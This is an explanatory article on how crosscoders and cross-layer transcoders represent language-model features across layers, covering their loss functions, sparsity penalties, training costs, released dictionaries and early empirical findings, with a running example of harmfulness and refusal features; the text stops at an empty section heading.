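# Cross-layer features: what crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders show about features that span network depth

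## Layers, features and what it means for a feature to span depth

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, then outputs a probability for each possible next token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens inside these networks in terms a person can follow, and they often study one layer at a time. For example, a researcher might record the activations at layer 15 (the numbers the network computes there for a given input) and look for recurring patterns.

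Two newer tools analyse many layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Five months later, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for diagramming a model's computation that uses a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. Both tools describe many features as present across a range of layers. Editing a single layer to change a model's behaviour may therefore reach only part of such a feature, and how much it reaches depends on what "feature", "span" and "edit" mean.

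### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it:

$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything layer $l$ computes. The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

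A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each attention head moves information from the residual stream of one token to the stream of another. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function, and the MLP adds a linear combination of the results back to the stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads" when it applies its input weights to the stream and "writes" when it adds its output.

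*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two consequences of this design that matter for depth. First, whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between adds its negative. The paper reports hints that this cancellation happens. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they clear from the stream what they have just read. Second, any layer can act directly on any later one. If $W_O$ is the output matrix of an early layer and $W_I$ the input matrix of a later layer, the product $W_I W_O$, which the paper calls virtual weights, gives the strength of the connection between them, however many layers lie in the middle. For example, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how a head in layer 1 can pass information directly to a head in layer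 5 when the directions that the first writes line up with those that the second reads. Such channels can be narrow. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced one mechanism to subspaces of only a few dimensions, which early components write into and later ones read from.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, the sentence mentioning a dog, or the user wanting help with something harmful. The usual working hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and $W_i$ is its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features can be nonlinear functions of the input even though the network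 represents them linearly. For example, whether a request is harmful is a complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it stores it as a multiple of one vector.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but networks appear to represent many more features than that, a phenomenon called superposition. In a toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more than two, along overlapping directions, when features were rarely active. Overlap causes interference, because a readout of one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function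 can filter out the small interference that remains. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

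*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition in the residual stream, a form of compression for storing features, from superposition among MLP neurons, where a layer has to compute more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps compute several features. The second kind hints at how a feature could span layers. If a feature has no neuron of its own and depends on many shared ones, those neurons need not all be in the same layer.

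Since features do not line up with neurons, researchers estimate their directions with sparse dictionaries. The basic type, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), maps the activation vector $h$ at one layer to a much longer vector $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, then reconstructs $h$ as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. A training penalty keeps all but a few entries of $z$ at zero on any one input. Each entry is a latent, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it represents. A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers. A cross-layer transcoder's latents each read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

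A latent is only a candidate for a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true directions are known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs of matching size. The SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. When some features fired far more often than others, as one would expect in real text, the share rose to between 7 and 9%. Nobody can run the same check on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

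### Three meanings of "spanning depth"

Suppose that researchers record a chat model while some users ask it how to steal a car and others ask it how to wash one. At every layer from 10 to 25 they find a direction along which the harmful requests score high and the harmless ones low. They conclude that the feature "this request is harmful" spans sixteen layers. At least three different mechanisms would produce that finding. (The layer numbers and amounts below are invented.)

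The simplest case is a feature that one layer writes and that then persists. For example, the MLP at layer 10 might detect that a request is harmful and add 6 units along a direction $d$. If no later layer adds or removes anything along $d$, the value is still 6 at layer 25. The feature spans depth only because it persists, but separate dictionaries for each layer will still learn it again every time. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with two features present over five layers and a third, computed from them, present over the last three. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents for this, while per-layer SAEs would produce thirteen, joined by many causal arrows that mostly show a feature "causing" itself one layer later.

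Alternatively, several layers build the feature jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. Layers 10, 11 and 12 each contain some of the neurons that detect harmful requests. Each layer uses only information that was in the stream before layer 10, such as the words "steal" and "car", and adds 2 units along $d$, so the reading climbs from 2 to 4 to 6. Lindsey and colleagues observe that, because the residual stream is a sum, two neighbouring layers can act as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. They think this arrangement is natural whenever a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

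The remaining possibility is that what looks like a single feature is a chain of distinct features, each computed from the one before. For example, layer 10 might detect that the text mentions a crime, layer 11 might use that result to compute that the user wants help with the crime, and layer 12 might use that in turn to compute that the model should refuse. These features are all active together on ordinary prompts, so a method that groups activity by the inputs on which it occurs may merge them into one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that in chat models, activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the fixed marker tokens that follow it cluster by whether the model refuses. Leaving out those markers lowered Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%.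 In a task built for the paper, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects on the reply. An apparent "harmful request" feature may therefore be two linked features.

Sometimes the features in a chain mean nearly the same thing, and each layer reads the feature and strengthens it. Ameisen and colleagues found such an amplification chain with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for the answer Denmark. A separate dictionary for each MLP layer gave a path of seven steps, each a Copenhagen feature that activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the path into features at layer 1. The collapsed path is easier to read, but it leaves out that the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that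 if the model itself works that way, the collapsed path misdescribes it.

Amplification and joint construction are the hardest pair to tell apart. In the invented example, an amplification chain could also give readings of 2, 4 and 6. The two differ in whether layer 11's contribution depends on what layer 10 wrote. That is a fact about the connections between layers, which a record of activations at each layer does not contain. Lindsey and colleagues called the gradual build-up of features in their crosscoder consistent with cross-layer superposition, but added that one layer might equally have produced a feature for the next to amplify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits crosscoders with distinguishing features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. Even if that is right, it separates only features written once from the rest.

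Real features may not follow a single pattern across layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) tracks features from layer to layer in the language model GPT-2 Large. A feature that responds to praise such as "excellent performance" has a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for reported speech splits into one for the content and one for the attribution, and some attribution features merge. A feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor.

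How many layers a feature spans also depends on what counts as the same feature at different layers. One rule requires the same direction at every layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) in effect uses this rule, because it trains a single SAE on the vectors from all layers as if they were separate examples, which gives each latent one direction at all depths. A crosscoder instead treats a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, and lets its direction change with depth, which Lindsey and colleagues call feature drift. A feature whose direction turns steadily with depth therefore spans many layers by the crosscoder's rule but only a few by the same-direction rule.

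### Edits at one layer, and probes

The most common way to edit a feature at one layer is to change the residual stream $h$ itself. To add a feature, one replaces $h$ with $h + \lambda v$ at the chosen layer, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Many experimenters compute $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. To remove a feature with unit direction $d$, one replaces $h$ with $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$, which leaves no component along $d$ at that point. Both edits act on the running total in the residual stream, regardless of which earlier layers contributed to it.

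An edit to one MLP layer's output is narrower, since it changes only what that MLP adds and leaves earlier contributions in place. But a latent of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so changing its output at one of them changes only part of its effect on later latents. Pushing along the latent's direction at every layer as the model runs risks counting the same effect twice, because the activity at layer 2, for example, may itself cause the activity at layer 3. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their circuits, they instead computed the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and held them fixed.

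One can also change a layer's weights. If $W$ is the output matrix of the MLP at layer 12, replacing it with $(I - dd^{\top})W$ prevents this MLP's weights from adding anything along $d$ on any input, which amounts to an output edit that is always on. Changing the input weights alters what the layer responds to. A weight change stays in the model, unlike a direction added while the model runs.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single linear map, that researchers fit to recorded activations to predict a label such as "harmful", without changing the network. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and put a successful probe near the bottom, as evidence that a property can be read from the activations. The claim that the network uses the property is stronger, and supporting it requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. In the car-theft example, accurate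 probes at all sixteen layers would fit a persisting feature, a jointly built one and a chain equally well.

### The claim under test

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitSteer*, a paper on steering language models, that high-level concepts are spread over the layers and evolve as the computation proceeds, so an intervention at a single point "captures only a fraction of the relevant computational structure". Applied to safety, the claim is that if features such as those for harmful requests, refusal or deception span many layers, any edit at one layer acts on only a partial version of the feature.

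The word "any" makes the claim strong, because it has to hold for residual-stream edits, MLP-output edits and weight edits, and for features that persist as well as features that several layers build. "Partial" is ambiguous. An edit might leave some of the feature's activity in the network, or some of the behaviour associated with the feature, and either can happen without the other. A model could go on refusing after an edit has removed its harmfulness feature, because something else also triggers refusal. Halving a feature might stop a behaviour altogether if the behaviour depends on a threshold. The claim is about the feature, so a change in behaviour is only indirect evidence for it.

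## How crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders work

Much of the evidence that features span many layers comes from crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). How many layers a feature spans in such a dictionary depends partly on the network and partly on the dictionary's design, mainly what it is trained to reconstruct and how much the training penalty increases with each extra layer.

### The crosscoder

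A crosscoder takes the activations at one token position from several layers and converts them into a single list of latents. Lindsey and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model. If $h_l$ is the residual stream vector at layer $l$, the latent activations are

$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W^l_{enc} h_l + b_{enc}\right)$

Every layer has its own encoder matrix $W^l_{enc}$, which gives one number per latent. For each latent, the crosscoder sums these numbers over the layers, adds the bias $b_{enc}$ and sets negative totals to zero. A latent therefore has one activation for all the layers, and weak signals at several layers can add up to a strong activation.

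Each layer also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer's activations:

$\hat h_l = W^l_{dec}\, z + b^l_{dec}$

Column $i$ of $W^l_{dec}$ is the direction along which latent $i$ writes at layer $l$. The length of this column, its norm, indicates how strongly the latent is present at that layer. Training minimises

$\sum_l \|h_l - \hat h_l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \|W^l_{dec,i}\|$

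The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each active latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors, adds up the results, and scales the sum by $\lambda$. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could bring it close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long.

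The invented harmful-request feature has readings of 2, 4 and 6 along a unit direction $d$ at layers 10, 11 and 12. Leaving out the bias, a crosscoder latent whose encoder vector is $d$ at all three layers has an activation of $2 + 4 + 6 = 12$. Decoder vectors of $d/6$, $d/3$ and $d/2$ then reproduce the readings exactly. The penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $12 \times (1/6 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 12$. Three separate SAEs would each need one latent with a decoder vector of length 1. Their activations would be 2, 4 and 6, so their penalties would also add up to 12. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form of penalty partly so that they could compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of per-layer SAEs.

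A latent has one activation for all layers, so its relative strength across layers is the same on every input. A latent that writes three times as strongly at layer 12 as at layer 10 does so on every token. If the network builds a feature up gradually on some prompts and writes it all at once on others, the crosscoder needs at least two latents to describe it accurately.

Lindsey and colleagues also rescaled each layer's activations before training so that every layer would contribute comparably to the loss. This affects how to read decoder norms. Suppose a feature's length in the residual stream stays at 6 units from layer 10 to layer 25 while the typical size of the stream doubles. After rescaling, the feature's decoder vector is half as long at layer 25 as at layer 10, so the feature appears to fade even though no layer has removed any of it.

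### When two layers share a feature

Before crosscoders, Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all layers. Lindsey and colleagues believe this was the first work to track features across layers without deciding in advance which features to look for. That dictionary gives each feature the same direction at every layer, while a crosscoder groups activity across layers by the inputs on which it occurs, so a feature's direction can change between layers.

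The two rules fail in different ways. Suppose a network stores a feature along $d$ at layer 10 and along a perpendicular direction $e$ at layer 14. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent, but the dictionary of Yun and colleagues needs two, which fire on the same tokens, and someone has to notice that they represent the same feature. However, a crosscoder can also merge harmfulness and refusal into one latent if the two occur together on nearly all the training text, with the harmfulness direction in the latent's early decoders and the refusal direction in its later ones. The same-direction rule would have put them in separate latents.

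A crosscoder latent whose direction changes across layers has a different vector for editing the feature at each layer, and the vector for layer 10 may have little effect at layer 14.

### Which layers a latent may read and write

The basic crosscoder is acausal. Its latents read from and write to all layers, so the reconstruction of layer 3 can use information that the network computed only at layer 17. This is acceptable for describing the activations compactly, but it means that a latent's activation doesn't indicate where in the network the feature arises.

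Weakly causal crosscoders remove this problem by restricting the encoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) define them as crosscoders in which each latent reads from only one layer and its decoders may reconstruct that layer and any later one. Information then flows in the same direction as in the network. An analyst can trace an effect at layer 10 directly back to a latent at layer 1, much as the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen path. Lindsey and colleagues warn, however, that such an explanation probably differs from what the network does.

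In a strictly causal crosscoder, a latent may write only to activations that the network computes after the point where the latent reads. The cross-layer transcoder is of this type, because an MLP's output comes after the stream that the MLP reads. Lindsey and colleagues note that strictly causal crosscoders cannot capture what attention layers compute. One remedy they propose is to record the attention pattern on a given prompt (how much each token position takes from each earlier one) and treat attention as a fixed linear operation on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues later adopted this for their attribution graphs.

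Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers, hoping to keep most of the benefit with less compute. As they widened the window from one layer to all of them, the loss moved fairly evenly from that of separate SAEs to that of a full crosscoder, so no width gave an especially good tradeoff between loss and compute. In another variant, the encoder reads the residual stream just before an MLP, and the decoders reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. A latent that has only an output decoder may be a feature that the MLP computes.

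### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace computation, so their dictionary reconstructs what each MLP adds to the residual stream, and leaves the contents of the stream itself alone. Let $h_l$ now be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $l$ reads, and $y_l$ that MLP's output. Each layer has its own set of latents:

$z^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{enc} h_l)$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each latent. McDougall and colleagues explain that this largely separates whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active.

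The prediction for an MLP adds up contributions from latents at its own layer and at all earlier layers:

$\hat y_l = \sum_{l' \le l} W^{l' \to l}_{dec}\, z^{l'}$

Here $W^{l' \to l}_{dec}$ holds the directions that latents encoded at layer $l'$ write into the prediction for layer $l$. A latent at layer 10 of an 18-layer model therefore has several decoder vectors, one for each MLP from layer 10 on, and each can have its own direction and length. The loss is

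$\sum_l \|\hat y_l - y_l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W^l_{dec,i}\|\, z^l_i\right)$

where $W^l_{dec,i}$ is all the decoder vectors of one latent joined end to end into a single long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for their 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and aimed for an average number of active latents in the low hundreds.

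A "span" therefore means something different in a CLT than in a crosscoder trained on the residual stream. For example, the MLP at layer 10 might write a feature that persists through layer 25. The crosscoder needs a decoder vector at every layer from 10 to 25, because the feature is present at all of them. The CLT latent needs one only at layer 10, because the later MLPs add nothing along $d$. A long span in a crosscoder can thus reflect persistence alone, while in a CLT it means that the latent's activation helps predict part of the outputs of several MLPs.

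A cross-layer transcoder latent can show which layers' MLP outputs contain a feature, but not why they contain it. If layers 10, 11 and 12 build the feature jointly from the same words in the prompt, a latent at layer 10 can read those words and write 2 units into each of the three predictions. If layers 11 and 12 instead amplify what layer 10 wrote, their outputs are still predictable from layer 10, so the same latent with the same decoder vectors fits equally well. The loss compares predicted and actual MLP outputs, and doesn't measure whether layer 11 would have written its share without layer 10.

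### What the penalty charges for each extra layer

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues and the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues differ in how they combine decoder norms. Take a latent with activation $z$ that has decoder vectors of equal length $n$ at $N$ layers. If the penalty adds the lengths layer by layer, as in the crosscoder, the latent costs

$z \sum_{l=1}^{N} n = N n z$

If the penalty uses the length of the concatenated vector, the cost before applying tanh is

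$z \sqrt{n^2 + n^2 + \dots + n^2} = \sqrt{N}\, n z$

Another option is to penalize each active latent regardless of its decoder. When $n z = 1$, the penalties for one latent and for $N$ separate latents that each write to one layer are as follows.

| Layers spanned | $N$ separate latents | One latent, summed norms | One latent, concatenated norm | One latent, simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
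| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Under summed norms, merging sixteen single-layer latents into one does not reduce the penalty. The only benefit is that the merged latent takes up one place in a dictionary of limited size, which leaves room for other features. Under the concatenated norm, merging cuts the penalty to a quarter. A crosscoder trained with the concatenated norm will therefore describe activity as spanning layers in cases where the summed-norm penalty would be the same either way.

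The summed and concatenated norms differ most in how they penalize small contributions. If a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 at its main layer and one of length 0.1 at another, the summed norm rises from 1 to 1.1, but the concatenated norm rises only to about 1.005. The concatenated norm therefore barely penalizes a latent for writing weakly to many layers, and even a slight gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. The summed norm penalizes every decoder vector in proportion to its length, which tends to push weak ones to exactly zero. This gives cleaner layer-specific latents, but can also make a latent look more local than the feature it represents.

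Lindsey and colleagues used summed norms in all their experiments. They acknowledged that the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model, and may be preferable when there is no need to find layer-specific features or compare losses with per-layer SAEs. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, describes the same effect for crosscoders trained on two models at once, where summing the norms separately favours latents that belong to only one model and a joint norm does not.

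For strongly active latents, the tanh in the CLT penalty further increases the advantage of one cross-layer latent over separate single-layer latents. If $c\,n z$ is 2 at a single layer, the penalty is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Spreading the latent over sixteen layers with equally long decoder vectors raises the penalty to $\tanh(8) \approx 1.00$, while sixteen separate latents would have a total penalty of about 15.4. Using summed norms inside the tanh would hardly matter here, since $\tanh(32)$ is also about 1. This may partly explain why Jakob Hansen saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers when he put summed norms into the penalty while training CLTs on the Qwen 3 models. The decoder norms did vary more widely, which made $c$ harder to set.

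McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly, pushing it towards a chosen target. TopK dictionaries keep only the $K$ most active latents. Neither method takes decoder length into account, so an active latent counts the same towards sparsity however many layers it writes to. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that when extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty, training favours CLTs that skip intermediate steps the network really takes.

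### What training costs

Crosscoders take a lot of computation to train. A crosscoder that reads and writes $L$ layers with $F$ latents takes as many arithmetic operations as $L$ single-layer SAEs with $F$ latents each. For an 18-layer model, a crosscoder with 100,000 latents therefore takes as much computation as eighteen SAEs with 1.8 million latents in total. Lindsey and colleagues found that at large compute budgets, their crosscoders needed about twice the computation of per-layer SAEs to reach the same loss. The weakly causal version needed slightly less computation than the full crosscoder to reach a given loss, but three to four times as many latents.

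For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of latents, but roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. With 16 layers, a CLT has 16 encoder matrices and $16 \times 17/2 = 136$ decoder matrices, while PLTs have 16 of each. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source training library, estimates that a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 48 latents per residual stream dimension has about 27.4 billion parameters. The formula behind that estimate counts only 136 matrices. Counting all 152 encoder and decoder matrices gives about 30.6 billion parameters, while the model itself has only about one billion.

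Ameisen and colleagues estimated, for outside groups, how much compute it would take to train CLTs on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or a little over a day on eight. One with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on three billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours on one H100. With equal training compute, they found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others, because a CLT needs far fewer latents in total to match a PLT.

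Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, with 65,536 latents per layer and 307 million tokens. Training one for GPT-2 took just over five hours. Both CLTs explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Part of a feature may lie in the unexplained variance, which makes any claim about how many layers the feature covers less certain.

Moving and storing the activations is also difficult. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) estimates that a billion tokens of activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fill more than 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues cut a cache for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding the activations to eight bits and compressing them.

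Several groups have looked for designs that need less compute than a CLT. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output, which training does not penalise. A feature written at layer 10 can pass through the maps at layers 11 and 12, so it acts as if it had decoders there. If MLPs mostly carry features forward linearly, perhaps along new directions, this should capture most of what a CLT gains. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but did not make clearly better circuits. They judged circuits by the share of influence on the model's output that they could trace back to the input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. On the Llama model, the skip maps helped, though less than a CLT did. McDougall and colleagues reported that skip connections improved both PLTs and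 CLTs on the Gemma 3 models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still list what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model as an open question.

### Dictionaries and software open to researchers

Researchers who cannot train their own dictionaries can now download Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025 for its Gemma 3 family of open models. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer, plus the cross-layer dictionaries in the table below. The weakly causal crosscoders cover four layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest model. A latent present at all four may have gained strength at any of the layers in between, but the crosscoder has no data on those layers.

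To save computation, McDougall and colleagues initialized their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. They went through the layers from earliest to latest, choosing latents to keep. Each time they kept one, they removed the later-layer latents whose encoders were most similar to its decoder direction. They then trained the remaining latents jointly. Decoder directions changed fairly little during this training, so some of the merging across layers reflects the matching step, which favours placing a feature at the earliest layer where a latent for it appears.

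Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes and displays attribution graphs from PLTs or CLTs. Users can also set latents to chosen values to see how the output changes. The library's tutorial runs on free cloud GPUs. Its documentation lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Hansen has published CLTs for Qwen 3 that work with the library.

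| Dictionary | Model | Size as published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly causal crosscoder, four layers | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 64k to 1M latents | McDougall and colleagues |
| CLT | Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | 256k or 512k | McDougall and colleagues |
| CLT | Gemma 2 2B | 426k or 2.5M | *circuit-tracer* |
| CLT | Llama 3.2 1B | 524k | *circuit-tracer* |
| CLT | GPT-OSS 20B | 131k | *circuit-tracer* |

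The sizes are not all comparable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which evaluates the smaller Gemma 2 CLT and the Llama CLT, explains that the number in each CLT's name is the width of its widest decoder, which receives latents from every layer. The Llama CLT's 524k latents therefore come to about 32,768 per layer.

CLT-Forge is a library for training new CLTs that covers every step from storing activations to drawing attribution graphs. It splits the latents across GPUs because the dictionary soon becomes too large for one GPU's memory. Once few enough latents are active, it multiplies only by the decoder vectors of the active ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains another library, built around TopK CLTs. Draye and colleagues note that Anthropic has not released its own training framework, and they name CLTs for larger models as future work.

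## What dictionaries trained on many layers find

In September and October 2024, three groups published measurements of how far features extend across a language model's layers. One trained a crosscoder, one trained a single SAE on all layers, and one matched the latents of separately trained SAEs. The reported spans range from a single layer to the whole model, partly because each group used its own rule for deciding when two layers contain the same feature. All three recorded activations or compared dictionary weights, and none tested what happens when a feature is changed. A larger study of a commercial model followed in July 2026.

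### One crosscoder against eighteen SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues compared the crosscoder for their 18-layer model with 18 SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer. They used the same sparsity coefficient for both, varied the number of latents and the length of training, and kept the best combination for each compute budget. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like results presented at a lab meeting.

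With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. If the total is 180,000, each SAE gets 10,000 latents for its layer, while the crosscoder can use all 180,000 at every layer. This helps only if the same latent is useful at several layers. If every feature belonged to one layer, the two losses would be about equal. The gap therefore reflects how much activity the layers share, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as redundant, linearly correlated structure.

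At equal training compute, the SAEs did better because they could have far more latents in total, enough to relearn the same feature at each layer.

The loss penalizes a feature at every layer where it is present, so it measures how simply each layer is described. Lindsey and colleagues also counted active latents over the whole model, so that a feature present at ten layers counts once in the crosscoder and up to ten times in the SAEs. By this measure the crosscoder did much better. Grouping SAE latents that fire together could in principle give the same reduction, but the researchers expect the randomness of SAE training to make this difficult.

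The residual stream alone would produce shared structure of this kind. What a layer writes to the stream persists in later layers, so a crosscoder would have an advantage even if each feature came from a single layer.

### How strongly a latent is present at each layer

Lindsey and colleagues chose 50 latents at random and plotted the norm of each one's decoder vector at every layer, scaled so that the largest was 1. For most latents, the norm peaks at one layer and falls on both sides of it. The drop is sometimes sudden, as one would expect of a feature local to a few layers, but more often it is gradual. Many latents keep a substantial norm at most or even all layers.

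The rise before the peak and the decline after it need separate explanations. Part of the decline may come from rescaling the activations before training, which makes a feature of constant length look weaker as the residual stream grows. The stream does grow in other models. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues found that its average length increases across the layers of Pythia, a family of open models.

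Rescaling makes early layers look stronger, so it cannot explain a gradual rise before the peak. The rise is consistent with both joint construction and amplification, and Lindsey and colleagues think that telling them apart would ideally take circuit analysis. The early part of a profile may also reflect something other than the feature. A latent's activation multiplies all its decoder vectors, and training sets the early ones to whatever best reconstructs the early layers. For example, a latent for harmful requests could have weak early vectors that represent words such as "steal", at layers where the network does not yet represent the request as harmful.

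Lindsey and colleagues found this variety of profiles consistent with how the loss fell evenly as they widened the window of their restricted crosscoders. If most features had covered about four layers, the loss would have fallen quickly until the window was four layers wide and then levelled off.

Later crosscoders for Pythia-410M also have broad profiles. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports high average norm coherence for them. This measure is 1 when all of a latent's decoder norm is at one layer, and it rises to the number of layers when the norm is equal at all of them. The paper adds a functional measure because a latent can have decoder vectors at many layers and still respond to information from only one.

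### Directions that change with depth

Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder latents change direction between layers. One latent's direction rotates across about the same range of layers where its norm fades. Another latent keeps a fairly steady direction wherever it is strong. A third persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even at layers where the latent remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections do not simply carry these features along.

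Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a feature's vector differs between layers 10 and 14, some layer in between must have added the difference. But drift in a decoder vector does not show what happened to the original direction. Suppose that layer 10 writes a feature along $d$, and that layer 12 adds an equally long vector along a perpendicular direction $e$ whenever the feature is present. The latent's decoder vector at layer 14 then points along $d + e$, and its cosine similarity with $d$ is about 0.71 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). If layer 12 instead cancels $d$ and writes $e$, the similarity is 0. Removing $d$ at layer 14 takes out part of the feature in the first case and nothing in the second. The vector along $e$ might even be a separate feature that usually accompanies the first.

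MLPs may be one source of drift. Lindsey and colleagues examined a crosscoder variant that reconstructs both the stream before an MLP and that MLP's output, and compared each latent's decoder norms in the two places. The latents fell into three clear clusters, with some present only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both.

One latent found only in the output responds to words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents that each respond to specific such words in specific contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw abstract latents built from more specific ones in this way, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

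For latents present in both the residual stream and the MLP output, the two decoder directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. The MLP appears to take a feature already in the stream and write it again along a partly different direction. For example, if the stream contains 6 units along $d$ and the MLP adds 2 units at an angle of 60 degrees to $d$, the sum points about 14 degrees away from $d$. A few layers of such additions would turn the feature far from its original direction. The clusters do not show whether the MLP responds to the feature itself or to the words from which earlier layers computed it. The MLP is part of an amplification chain only if it responds to the feature itself.

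### One token against many tokens

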